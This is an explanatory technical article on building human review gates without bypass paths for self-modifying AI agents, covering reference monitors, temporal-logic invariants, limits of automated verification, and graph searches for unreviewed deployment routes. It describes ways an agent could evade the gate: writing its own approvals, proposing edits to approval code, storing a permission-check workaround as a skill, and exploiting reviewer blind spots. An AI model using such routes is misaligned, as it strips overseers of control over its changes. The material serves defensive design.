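# Human review gates without bypass paths in self-modifying AI systems

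## What a review gate is and what it means for it to have no bypass

A review gate is a step in a software process where a person approves or rejects a proposed change before it can take effect. Some AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools) now write changes to their own instructions, tools or code. If such an agent has a review gate, a person decides whether its next version replaces the current one.

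The gate has no bypass if no possible sequence of steps can put a version into service without a valid approval of that version. Any sequence that can is a bypass path, even if it involves no attacker or devious agent. A shortcut that lets small fixes go into service without approval counts, for example.

### What a system can change about itself

Self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system proposes or makes to itself. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts the changeable parts into the model (the numerical weights that training produces), the context (instructions and long-term memory), the tools, and the architecture that connects one or several agents.

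Much recent work changes the software around a model, known as the harness, rather than the model's weights. The preprint *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration that govern how a model runs. It lists the harness's components as the main execution loop, tools and skills, the construction of each model input, memory, the shortening of long inputs, scheduling, and an infrastructure layer with sandboxes, permissions, approvals and logs.

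A reviewer can read an edit to the harness, such as a changed instruction or tool, line by line and compare it with the previous version. Wei and colleagues point out that explaining why two sets of weights behave differently may take controlled experiments. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that production systems treat changes to weights as out of scope for now, and that people review new skills (stored procedures the agent can reuse).

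Not everything an agent writes down counts as self-modification. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, an agent that adds lines to a log or shortens its context under fixed rules has not changed its harness, but one that learns a reusable procedure may have. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), also a preprint, gives the example of two coding agents that find the same workaround for a permission check. One produces an unsafe response and retains nothing. The other stores the workaround as a skill, earns a high task score with it and uses it again, and a model trained on those workflows may later inherit the shortcut.

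Gong and colleagues add two easily forgotten parts: the evaluator, which scores candidate changes, and the updater, which generates them. A change to the procedure that admits skills can affect many later updates, whereas an unsafe skill affects the tasks that use it.

### The cycle of change

Gong and colleagues write one round of improvement as three operations. The updater draws a set of candidates from the system's current state and recent experience. A selection step, which the evaluator guides, picks one candidate, Δ. A commit step then produces the next state from the current one:

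S(t+1) = F(S(t), Δ)

A review gate belongs between the selection and the commit.

In a working system the cycle usually has five steps: propose, test, review, deploy and monitor. The proposer, which writes the candidate, has no permission to activate it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes such a cycle for skills. The agent's new skill first runs in an isolated environment. If it passes, it moves to a staging library, and a human reviewer decides whether to promote it to the production library. The system logs the time and author, human or agent, of every addition, modification or deletion. Afterwards, the operators periodically run the agent on a fixed set of tasks to check whether its behaviour has drifted. If nobody approves a candidate, the existing version stays in use.

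Deployment is the moment a candidate becomes the version that acts. Wei and colleagues distinguish keeping candidates in an archive for further search from promoting one into the software that later tasks use. Only promotion is deployment. Deployment can be hard to spot because it isn't always labelled as such. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that installs a software package and can then do anything the package can do. A browser agent that adds an extension may gain access to the cookies that keep a user logged in. In both cases, a different system is now running without having gone through a release process.

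### Tests, monitoring and stop buttons

A program that accepts or rejects candidates without a human decision is an automated check, even if its designers call it a gate. The literature uses "gate" loosely. *Masked Erosion* (2026), a preprint, applies the word to the acceptance step in systems that rewrite their own code or harness, such as the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The preprint is about what happens to safeguards that the score barely measures. A rule against a dangerous action may add nothing to a benchmark result, so a version without the rule can score just as well and be kept.

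*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a more careful automated check. An improver proposes a change, and a program admits it only if it meets five conditions, which the researchers checked over all 72 inputs that can reach the gate. One condition prevents the improver from editing its own acceptance criteria, and another prevents adoption based on stale tests alone. On one small model, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%, and the program also rejected a candidate that made accuracy worse. These results come from a preprint in which the researchers tested their own system. The fixed acceptance criteria are worth copying in a human gate, but no person decides what to admit in that loop. According to Gong and colleagues, tests before the commit provide evidence for a decision but do not themselves authorize deployment.

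Monitoring comes too late to be a gate, since it can only detect a version that has already acted. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) considers whether reliably recording a breach could replace preventing it. Its example is a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, which a thief can easily break into but not without leaving visible damage. It notes that computer systems rarely take this approach, because a break-in leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can erase the traces. This objection applies at least as strongly to an agent that can write to its own logs.

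A stop button interrupts something already under way. If the responsible person is away, a process with only a stop button keeps running, while a process behind a gate waits. Stop controls also depend on the software underneath them. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a monitor whose guarantee holds only if every operation with an outside effect waits for a release before it acts. A dependable stop control therefore needs some of the same machinery as a gate, though it serves a different purpose.

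### The reference monitor

The idea of a check that nothing can bypass predates current agents by half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, dealt with computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The threat was a legitimate user who could write programs and might use them to switch off the controls. As a defence, the study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorized types of reference.

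The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each protected thing, and the permitted operations in the cells. For a review gate, the table is very small. The protected operation is making a version active, and the proposer's cell is empty because the proposer isn't permitted to do this.

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

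A review gate is *tamper-proof* if the agent cannot alter the gate's code, the list of reviewers, the stored approvals or the credentials used to switch versions. For example, an agent that can write to the approval record can approve its own changes.

*Always invoked* means that every deployment passes through the gate, whatever its size or urgency. Anderson concluded that if a system suspends the check for a group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards as the check. A script that can deploy without review is therefore part of the gate, and the people responsible for the gate have to protect and examine that script as closely as the rest of it.

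The requirement that the gate be *small enough to analyse* limits how much it can do. If nobody can read the whole gate, nobody can know that it works in all cases. This is a reason not to use a language model to enforce the reviewer's decision, although a model may still help the reviewer prepare it.

Anderson's example of failure was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling GCOS III, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off. While GCOS III worked for a user, it was in effect an extension of that user, so the check was not always invoked. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete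 analysis, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. A deployment service that has administrator rights and acts on an agent's request is in a similar position.

Saltzer and Schroeder generalized the second requirement into the principle of complete mediation, which requires every access to every protected object to be checked for authority. They explicitly included initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. For an agent, these are the first installation, restarting after a crash, returning to an older version and manual repair by an engineer, each of which can change which version is running.

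In their account, the principle also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, so a gate must be able to tell a reviewer's approval from a message the agent wrote. They were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update every remembered result when someone's authority changes.

Two of their other principles apply here. *Fail-safe defaults* means denying access unless permission has been granted, so if the review service crashes or the reviewer does not reply, the old version stays. *Separation of privilege* means that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. An operator could require two reviewers for a change, or let one person approve it and another release it.

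Recent work on AI agents applies these ideas but still has to rule out bypasses. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a component called the Airlock checks an obligation before it executes any operation that an agent requests. The preprint states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, and it relies on isolation to ensure this. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists the exclusion of alternative paths among its deployment assumptions. Even if a gate's design is sound, someone therefore has to examine the actual installation to determine whether the gate can be bypassed.

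*From Intent to Execution Grant* adds that a reference monitor enforces whatever policy its designers give it. The concept specifies where in a system enforcement must happen, but not who must approve a change or on what evidence. It also does not affect a person's ability to judge a change, which is limited.

### Why the gate must lie outside the system

The trusted computing base of a system is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system's guarantee to hold. Other parts can misbehave without breaking the guarantee, so a smaller trusted computing base leaves less to examine.

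For a review gate, the set includes the program that compares a candidate with the approvals on file, the store that holds those approvals, the login system that identifies the reviewer, the credentials that switch versions, and the operating system under all of these. It also includes the screen on which the reviewer sees the change, because if it displays the wrong version, the reviewer approves a change they haven't seen. The agent's model, its prompts and the proposer should all be outside the set. The automated tests can also be outside, because a broken test cannot deploy anything, though it can mislead a reviewer into a bad decision.

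If the agent can modify the gate, it might propose a reasonable-looking clean-up of the approval code. If a busy reviewer accepts it, the gate might then let through a class of changes that nobody looks at, even though each later deployment still goes through a step named "review". Gong and colleagues conclude that approval must remain under an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. Wei and colleagues take the same position on scoring, where candidates may revise the harness's internal critics but not the final assessment.

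Wei and colleagues include permissions and approvals in the harness, which is what these systems revise. A designer who lets an agent improve "the harness" without further limits therefore also lets it change the approval step. Wei and colleagues call for independent safeguards on runtime privileges and consequential actions, but an implementer still has to enforce them through file permissions and credentials.

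Saltzer and Schroeder's test for an access boundary is to ask whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Answering requires checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the list of people who do, whether he can change who may change that list, and so on. The same test applies to a review gate, with an agent in place of O'Hara and a deployment in place of the file. The agent may be unable to deploy but able to edit the configuration file that names the reviewers, or to use an account that administers it. The chain of permissions has to end with people whose authority the agent cannot change, and those people need a separate route for maintaining the gate.

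The prompt is the worst place for the gate. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a preprint that tests three command-line coding agents, explains that the model receives the rule and the untrusted data as one input, so the data can override the rule meant to govern it. Better wording or training does not remove this problem. The gate must be outside the model, but that is not enough, because it must also cover every path. If a second model acts as the monitor, it too reads text that the agent controls.

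### The condition as a formula

An invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment of every possible run. For a review gate it reads: whenever a version goes into service, a person has already approved that same version. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, this becomes, for each version v:

**G( deploy(v) → O approve(v) )**

G means "always", the arrow means "implies", and O means "once", or at some time up to now. *Reelay* (2026), which describes a tool for monitoring such formulas, includes the present moment in "once". *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) uses the same letters in a logic with variables. The variable v ties each deployment to its own approval. Without it, one approval at the beginning of the year would cover every later version.

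Formulas of this form are already used for other prerequisites. *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy rules among cooperating agents, includes a sample policy that lets an agent send outreach messages to patients only if a database query occurred in the last 3,600 seconds. An operator can similarly make approvals expire after a day by limiting O to the last 86,400 seconds.

The condition also has an equivalent form that some readers find easier, "not deploy v, unless and until approve v":

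**¬deploy(v) W approve(v)**

The W stands for "weak until". Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* defines p W q as holding if p is true forever, or if p is true until q occurs. The two forms agree on every run. If nobody ever approves v, both forbid its deployment. If someone does approve v, both forbid deployment before the first approval and permit it from then on. The ordinary "until" would be a mistake here because it also requires q to happen eventually, so a reviewer who permanently rejected v would violate the rule.

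Specialists call this the precedence pattern, meaning that one condition must always come before another. According to *Events in Linear-Time Properties*, the pattern is part of a catalogue that grew out of a study of specifications with more than 500 temporal properties.

A system that never deploys anything satisfies the formula, so the formula does not guarantee that review is prompt or that good changes are ever deployed.

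**Revocation.** With the formula as it stands, an approval lasts for ever. That is a problem if a reviewer later finds a flaw in a version and wants to prevent anyone from going back to it. The repair uses S, "since":

**G( deploy(v) → ( ¬revoke(v) S approve(v) ) )**

To be deployable, v must have an approval that nobody has since revoked. A new approval after a revocation makes v deployable again.

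The stronger formula still applies only at the moment of deployment. If v is already running when the reviewer withdraws approval, v can keep running without violating the formula. Saltzer and Schroeder describe the same problem with a file that is in use when its owner withdraws access. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off immediately may be severely disruptive. An operator who wants revocation to apply to running versions needs a second rule and a stop control to enforce it.

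One approval of v also satisfies the formula no matter how many copies the operator starts. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* that a self-modifying agent can retain several successful branches at once, and that budgets and permissions multiply if each successor receives a fresh copy of the original grant.

### Three short histories

A trace is a list of events in the order in which they happened. The table applies the basic formula to three of them.

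| Trace | Events in order | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved first | propose(v1), test(v1), approve(v1), deploy(v1) | Yes |
| Approved late | propose(v1), test(v1), deploy(v1), approve(v1) | No, it fails at deploy(v1) |
| Edited after approval | propose(v1), test(v1), approve(v1), edit v1 into v2, deploy(v2) | No, it fails at deploy(v2) |

In the trace with late approval, the reviewer's signature does not undo the violation, because v1 was already acting when it arrived. An auditor who only checks that every deployed version has an approval on file would miss this. The auditor also has to check that each approval came before the version started acting, so the records need trustworthy timestamps.

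The edited version is the harder case because a person did approve the version before the edit. Even if the edit changed only one character, v2 was deployed without prior approval. If the log identifies changes by name and both versions are called "login-fix", it will show an approval of login-fix followed by a deployment of login-fix, and the formula will come out true on a misleading record. To prevent this, v has to stand for exact contents. An artifact digest can do this because it is a cryptographic fingerprint that changes whenever the contents change.

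An agent consists of much more than its code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests binding an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its system prompt, model identity, tool list and memory state. Any change to these would invalidate the credentials and force a new authorization. The paper presents this as a direction for research and notes that fingerprinting the configuration in a meaningful way is awkward because much of it is ordinary language.

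### An agent with eight steps

A coding agent that can propose changes to its own tools and instructions might follow eight steps: start, propose, test, review, deploy, monitor, revise and exit. An engineer can draw these as a control-flow graph, a diagram whose nodes are the steps and whose edges are the permitted moves between them.

| From | To | When | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | propose | always | intended |
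| propose | test | always | intended |
| test | propose | the tests fail | intended |
| test | review | the tests pass | intended |
| review | deploy | the reviewer approves | intended |
| review | propose | the reviewer rejects | intended |
| deploy | monitor | always | intended |
| monitor | exit | the work is finished | intended |
| monitor | revise | the version needs a repair | intended |
| test | deploy | the change counts as "minor" | added later |
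| revise | deploy | the repair is urgent | added later |

The original design had only the first nine edges, and none led onward from the revise step. The team that runs the agent added the other two for convenience. The edge from test to deploy spares reviewers from checking "minor" changes, and the edge from revise to deploy lets an urgent repair go out quickly. An engineer can trace the routes to deployment by hand in a graph this small, and algorithms can do the search in larger ones.

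## What theory says a gate can and cannot guarantee

If the team removed the two edges it had added to the eight-step agent, every new version would go before a reviewer, but the reviewer could still approve a bad one. A small program can ensure that no version goes into service without approval. However, there are proofs that no program can correctly decide, for every possible change, whether the new version is any good.

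### Why a monitor can enforce prior approval

As the trace with late approval showed, nothing can repair a breach of the approval rule afterwards. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, in the technical sense that every run that breaks it has a finite opening part after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. For the review gate, this opening part ends at deploy(v1).

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, examined mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule, as reference monitors and firewalls do. Such a mechanism has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that this limits the mechanism to enforcing safety properties. It cannot enforce a rule that compares several possible runs, because it observes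 only one. It also cannot allow a violation that a later step might correct, because the program might stop before that step.

Prior approval is a safety property that a simple monitor can enforce. Schneider describes monitors as automata, which are machines with a set of states and permitted moves between them. One of his examples uses two states to forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file. A monitor for the review gate also needs two states for each version, "not approved" and "approved". Approval moves a version to "approved", revocation moves it back, and only approved versions can be deployed. In practice, the monitor only has to keep a list of approved fingerprints.

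The approval rule does not require anyone to deploy good changes, and this kind of monitor could not enforce such a requirement. However long a change has waited, someone could still deploy it tomorrow, so the monitor can never detect a violation. In Schneider's parallel example, a seller has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block everything the seller might do except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver it.

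"The reviewer answers within 24 hours" is a safety property, because it is violated the moment the time runs out. A monitor cannot enforce it, though, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider uses a similar time limit to show that some safety properties are unenforceable. The monitor can enforce the one-day expiry of approvals, because it only has to refuse a deployment.

Schneider's result assumes that the monitor can stop the program and that it meets two of Anderson's requirements, being tamper-proof and always invoked. Whether it is always invoked depends on what counts as a relevant step. In the message example, the definition of "send" has to cover every way of sending a message, including obscure ones deep inside the program. Similarly, the theorem covers only the deployments that a release monitor detects. A monitor that detects only calls to the release script will miss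 an agent that overwrites a prompt file in the running installation.

### Holding a change until someone decides

Schneider's basic monitor ends a program that attempts a forbidden step. That would be a harsh response to an agent that asks to deploy a version too early. Most operators would rather hold the request and carry it out if a reviewer approves it.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) analysed monitors with more options. Some can drop a single action, some can insert one, and an edit automaton can do both. They judged each kind by whether it is *sound* (everything it lets out obeys the rule) and *transparent* (it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the rule).

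One example is a system that requires an authenticated login, where an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated login alone. A monitor that can only stop the program has no correct response to the unauthenticated login. If it lets the login through, the authenticated one may never come, and if it stops the program, it may cut off a legitimate run. A monitor that can drop actions drops the first login and waits for the second.

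For the basic approval rule, this extra power only makes the gate more convenient, but an update in several parts may need it. Suppose a version consists of three files, and a rule requires the installation to hold either all the old files or all the new ones. Replacing the first file breaks this rule and replacing the third restores compliance, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor could enforce it by holding the first two files until the third arrives, provided it can then install all three in one operation. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that edit automata can enforce every safety property and some rules that are not safety properties.

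*Edit Automata* notes that delaying an action may change what a program does if the program needs the result before it can continue. This applies to an agent that waits for its deployment request to succeed, so its software needs a way to handle a "pending" response.

Two later papers, Basin et al. (2012) and Khoury and Hallé's *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), distinguish actions that a monitor can suppress or insert from those it can only observe. In a review gate, the monitor should control deployments but only observe approvals, because a monitor that could insert an approval could replace the reviewer.

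### Why no program can judge every change

Whether a change is good depends on what the new version will do with inputs that nobody has tried yet. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a general test for this. It covers any property of a program's behavior, rather than its text, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can check an arbitrary program for such a property and always finish with the correct answer.

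Jilk (2016) applied the theorem to agents in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*. In his model, an agent alternates between choosing an action and receiving an input, and a set of acceptable histories represents the rules of good behaviour. He assumes that the rules forbid something and always leave the agent at least one permitted action. Under these assumptions, no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will always follow the rules.

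The theorem still allows proofs about particular agents. For instance, it is easy to prove that an agent that never acts does nothing forbidden. But Jilk points out that developers would have to prove compliance again after every code change, and that learning makes each proof harder. A self-modifying agent would therefore need a new proof in every round.

### Accepting only proven improvements

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after an internal search has found a proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility, the quantity it is built to maximize.

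*The Self-Improvement Problem*, a preprint by Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), explains that a machine that accepts only rewrites it can prove are improvements will never accept one that fails to improve it, provided its proof system is sound. But it will miss infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a new version is better may require proving that the old version would never have produced the right answer, however long it ran, and no fixed proof system can prove every true statement of this kind.

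A further problem arises when a machine has to trust another machine that reasons as it does. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, describes this problem, often called the Löbian obstacle, following a paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Machine M reasons in a formal system S and may perform a certain action once it has verified a statement A. To save work, it builds an assistant that also reasons in S, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M now knows that A is provable in S. To act, it needs A itself, and therefore this step:

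**Prov_S(A) → A**

Löb's theorem states that a consistent system S that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that it can prove anyway. M therefore has to get the full proof from its assistant and check it line by line, even though it knows how the check will turn out.

Weaver shows that the problem remains even if M is allowed to act once it has proved that A is provable. M may have proved that each of the statements A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, and still be unable to conclude that all of them are true. A machine that permanently hands control to a successor has a similar difficulty, because it has to rely on conclusions that the successor has not yet reached. Weaver proposes a system that proves a weaker claim about itself, that every statement it proves is rationally justified. The system leaves out the general step from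 "justified" to "true" because including it would make the system contradictory.

A review gate can avoid the obstacle by keeping a fixed proof checker outside the agent and requiring a full proof of each change. The agent then never has to prove that the checker is reliable, because people have decided to rely on it.

### A change that depends on the verdict

Moser and colleagues ask whether an automated gate, such as a test suite or a model that reviews code, could be right about every proposed change. Their model treats each agent as a program. J(p) stands for the true quality of program p. The gate V receives the current agent p and a candidate q, always finishes, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. They want the gate to have two qualities:

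- **Soundness:** if V(p,q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate never accepts a change that isn't an improvement.
- **Completeness:** if J(q) > J(p), then V(p,q) = 1. The gate never rejects a real improvement.

A gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but the theorem shows that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

The proof uses a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let the current agent p output 0, so that its score is 0. The candidate q runs the gate on its own case and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

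**q outputs 0 if V(p,q) = 1, and outputs 1 if V(p,q) = 0**

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, so the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way, so q exists.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are old and that this theorem comes close to restating Rice's, but they extend it in several ways. A gate that only has to find one improvement among the proposals, if there is one, also fails in some cases, even if it can read the proposer's code. No gate that makes random choices can keep its error rate to a third or less on every input either, because an ordinary program could then work through all the gate's possible choices and give the more likely answer. Hiding the gate's code may prevent a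 proposer from constructing q, but q still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict the gate. The paper includes a machine-checkable version of its three main theorems.

Limits on time and on the number of proposals restore a weaker form of the guarantee. Suppose the gate runs at most B candidates for at most T steps each, and also limits the time for generating each one. It can then try them all and return one that does better within T steps, if there is one. The trick with q no longer works because the gate itself needs more than T steps, so a candidate that ran the gate inside itself would run out of time and score 0.

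The weaker guarantee covers only performance within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises while true performance falls. With ten tasks, the first version solves all of them, but too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update brings one task within the time limit and breaks another. After five updates, the measured score is 5, but the system can solve only five tasks. Each update met the gate's criterion without any deception. A human reviewer who looked only at the scores would also have seen five improvements. The preprint recommends periodically repeating the tests with a longer limit.

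### How small errors add up

A gate that is rarely wrong on a single decision can still fail over a long series. Suppose a gate accepts 1% of harmful proposals and its errors are independent. Out of 500 harmful proposals, it will accept five on average, and the probability that it stops all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

For the total risk to stay bounded, the error rate has to fall as proposals accumulate. If the nth harmful proposal gets through with probability 0.01/n², the expected number that get through stays below 0.017 however many are submitted, because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6, or about 1.645.

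| Harmful proposals so far (n) | Chance that at least one got through, at a constant 1% | Error rate needed at the nth, under 0.01/n² | Expected number through so far, under 0.01/n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.01% | 0.0155 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.0001% | 0.0163 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.000004% | 0.0164 |

The last error rate in the table is one in 25 million. To confirm it with 95% confidence, an operator would have to test the gate on about 75 million harmful changes, more than any human reviewer could examine, and find no misses.

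The expected number of misses is five whether or not the errors are independent, but the 99.3% chance of at least one miss holds only if they are. If all the misses come from one blind spot, they tend to occur together, and an agent that learns from past approvals may find the blind spot and keep using it. A second reviewer with independent errors would reduce the miss rate from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of at least one miss in 500 harmful proposals to 4.9%. If both reviewers rely on the same misleading summary, the second adds very little protection.

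Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a preprint by a single author, asks whether a gate can keep its total risk bounded and still let a system go on changing. The false acceptance rate δ_n is the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe. The true positive rate TPR_n is the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The preprint sets two conditions:

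**Σ δ_n < ∞ and Σ TPR_n = ∞**

If errors are independent and the gate's false acceptance rate is never 100%, the first condition implies a positive probability that no unsafe change ever gets through. Scrivens at one point calls this "almost surely safe", which is too strong, because a positive probability may be far below 1. The second condition rules out gates that are safe only because they reject nearly everything.

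The main result concerns classifiers, which judge a change by a set of measured features. Safe and unsafe changes overlap in these features. To reject nearly all the unsafe ones, a classifier must also reject most of the safe ones that resemble them. Scrivens expresses this as a limit on each decision:

**TPR_n ≤ C · δ_n^β**

C is a constant that depends on how different the two groups are, and β lies between 0 and 1. For example, with the schedule 0.01/n² and a β of 0.75, the true positive rate is at most a constant divided by n^1.5. The sum of these rates is finite, so the second condition fails. Under a mild assumption about the overlap, it also fails for any false acceptance rate that falls at least as fast as 1/n^p with p greater than 1.

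The preprint points out that the theorem has a gap, because a classifier may meet both conditions if the error rate falls more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n). Scrivens therefore also calculates a limit for finite series. For a million changes, with an expected total of one unsafe acceptance and bell-shaped feature distributions one standard deviation apart, the best classifier's true positive rates add up to about 87. The total for a gate that accepted half of all safe changes would be 500,000.

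Scrivens's alternative is a verifier, which accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is safe. Its false acceptance rate is zero, and it can still accept some changes. In Scrivens's example, a system is known to be safe by a margin m. If its behaviour shifts by at most L per unit of change in its parameters, any change smaller than m/L keeps it safe.

The experiment on a language model is weaker than the theory. Scrivens tested 50 changes inside a chosen radius on GPT-2, an early language model, and all 50 were safe. Outside the radius, 8 of 100 were unsafe. However, "safe" meant only that the model's ability to predict text had not worsened beyond a threshold. Scrivens also estimated L from samples and added a safety factor, so the zero error rate depends on that estimate. The true positive rate counts safe changes whether or not they are useful, so a verifier could meet the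 second condition by accepting trivial adjustments forever.

### How far the results reach a human gate

Moser and colleagues state that their theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a human, because such a gate isn't a computable procedure in their sense. This exemption removes an obstacle, but it isn't evidence that people judge changes well. A gate can lose the exemption in practice if its reviewer approves every change that passes the tests, because the tests then determine the outcome. A proposer can also learn from a reviewer's comments and decisions what tends to win approval, as it can with an automated gate.

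Scrivens's limit on classifiers applies to any accept-or-reject decision, whether by a person or a program, that is based on features in which safe and unsafe changes overlap. A reviewer who gets only a one-page summary in which harmful and harmless changes look alike faces the same trade-off as a program. But the reviewer can also read the code, run the change in isolation or demand a proof, and any of these may separate two changes that looked identical in the summary.

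Other assumptions fit a human gate less well. Scrivens's theorem covers continuous changes to a model's parameters, and the preprint leaves discrete changes to future work. Edits to prompts, tools and code are discrete, so the theorem doesn't directly cover most changes to a harness. The asymptotic result also assumes an endless series of changes, but Scrivens accepts that a classifier may be adequate for up to about a hundred if the operator can tolerate some risk.

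The more harmful changes any gate reviews, the more likely it is to miss at least one, and this includes human gates. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting how many changes an agent may propose. If a gate misses 1% of harmful proposals, cutting their number from 500 to 50 lowers the chance of at least one miss from 99.3% to 39.5%. The rate at which human reviewers actually miss harmful changes has to be measured in experiments.

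### Fixed filters and restricted changes

Some designs avoid the general problem because they never have to judge an arbitrary program. Jilk describes a fixed filter, which he calls a deontological governor, between an agent and the outside world. It receives the agent's history and next proposed action, and passes the action on only if the rules allow it. The filter doesn't need to predict the agent's later actions. If a program can decide whether an action complies with the rules, developers can verify the filter once and keep it while the agent's code changes.

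The enforcement part of a review gate is a filter of this kind for a single action, deployment. Its rule is easy to decide because the filter only checks whether the version has a valid approval, leaving the difficult judgement to the reviewer.

Filters that try to judge behaviour more broadly have difficulty dealing with consequences. Jilk's example is the rule "never kill a human". A list of forbidden methods will never be complete, and a rule against causing a death requires deciding what counts as a cause. A filter can control which commands leave the system, but it would need a reliable model of the world to control their consequences.

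Another option is to restrict the changes an agent can propose. Moser and colleagues list restricted update languages among the ways to recover guarantees, and Scrivens makes an exception for systems that confine changes to a region verified in advance. For example, an agent might be allowed to choose one of 12 instruction texts and a timeout that is a whole number of seconds from 1 to 60. People could test all 720 possible versions before the agent starts. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a table of correct answers exists for any finite list. But someone still has to fill in the table, and each version can encounter situations that the tests left out. The agent also can't invent anything that isn't on the list.

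Both designs work only if the restriction survives the agent's own changes. Jilk notes that the rules must forbid tampering with the filter and every successor must use the same filter. A successor would therefore need the same kinds of input and output as the original, with the same meanings. He adds that it is unclear whether a program can always decide if an agent's actions install the filter correctly.

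## Static analysis that searches for paths around the review step

A filter in front of deployment protects only the routes that pass through it, so someone has to check that no route to deployment avoids it. In a workflow larger than the eight-step agent, with steps spread over many source files, this check calls for static analysis, which examines software without running it.

A test run reveals a path around review only if the run takes that path, and a team might use its path for urgent repairs only twice a year. A static search checks every path in the diagram of permitted moves. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the search covers a finite set of moves rather than everything the program might do.

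### From source code to a typed graph

Many developers build agents with a framework, a software library for connecting model calls, tools and human checkpoints. Each framework has its own way of describing the workflow in code. An extractor is a program that turns this description into a graph.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes extractors for four frameworks. In LangGraph, the developer lists the steps and edges. In CrewAI, the developer lists tasks, and the edges depend on whether the tasks run in sequence or under a manager. AutoGen agents take turns in a group chat, so the speaking order determines the edges. Google ADK nests agents inside one another, so the extractor has to flatten them into a single graph.

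The result is a typed graph, in which each node is labeled by kind. Xavier and colleagues use eight kinds: entry, exit, tool, language model, router, human, subgraph and pass-through. A router chooses the next step. In the running example, start is the entry, propose and revise are language-model nodes, test and deploy are tools, and review is a human node. The search relies on these labels as much as on the edges, because it must identify the review and deployment steps.

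Some approvals don't have a node of their own. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, give the example of a research agent that can hand its work to a second agent, which has a tool for sending email. A setting on that tool requires approval for every use, and the code contains no separate review step. They therefore record each possible transfer of control as a triple:

**(a, g, t)**

Agent a can pass control to t, a tool or another agent, under the control policy g. If no policy applies, the symbol ⊥ replaces g. This distinguishes a guarded route to a tool from an unguarded route to the same tool.

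### Deleting the review step

The simplest search checks whether a version could still reach deployment if the review step were removed. It deletes every human node and its edges, then follows the remaining edges from the start and marks every step it can reach. If it marks deploy, at least one route avoids all human nodes; otherwise, every route from start to deploy passes through at least one.

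The search can also record which step led to each newly marked step. It can then follow these records back from deploy and print a witness path, a concrete sequence of steps that shows how the rule can fail.

In the running example, the search removes review and moves from start to propose to test. Two edges lead on from test, one back to propose and one to deploy. The witness path is:

**start → propose → test → deploy**

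The team removes the edge for "minor" changes and repeats the search. From test, the only way on is now back to propose. The search never reaches deploy, so the check passes. Yet the agent can still do this:

**start → propose → test → review → deploy → monitor → revise → deploy**

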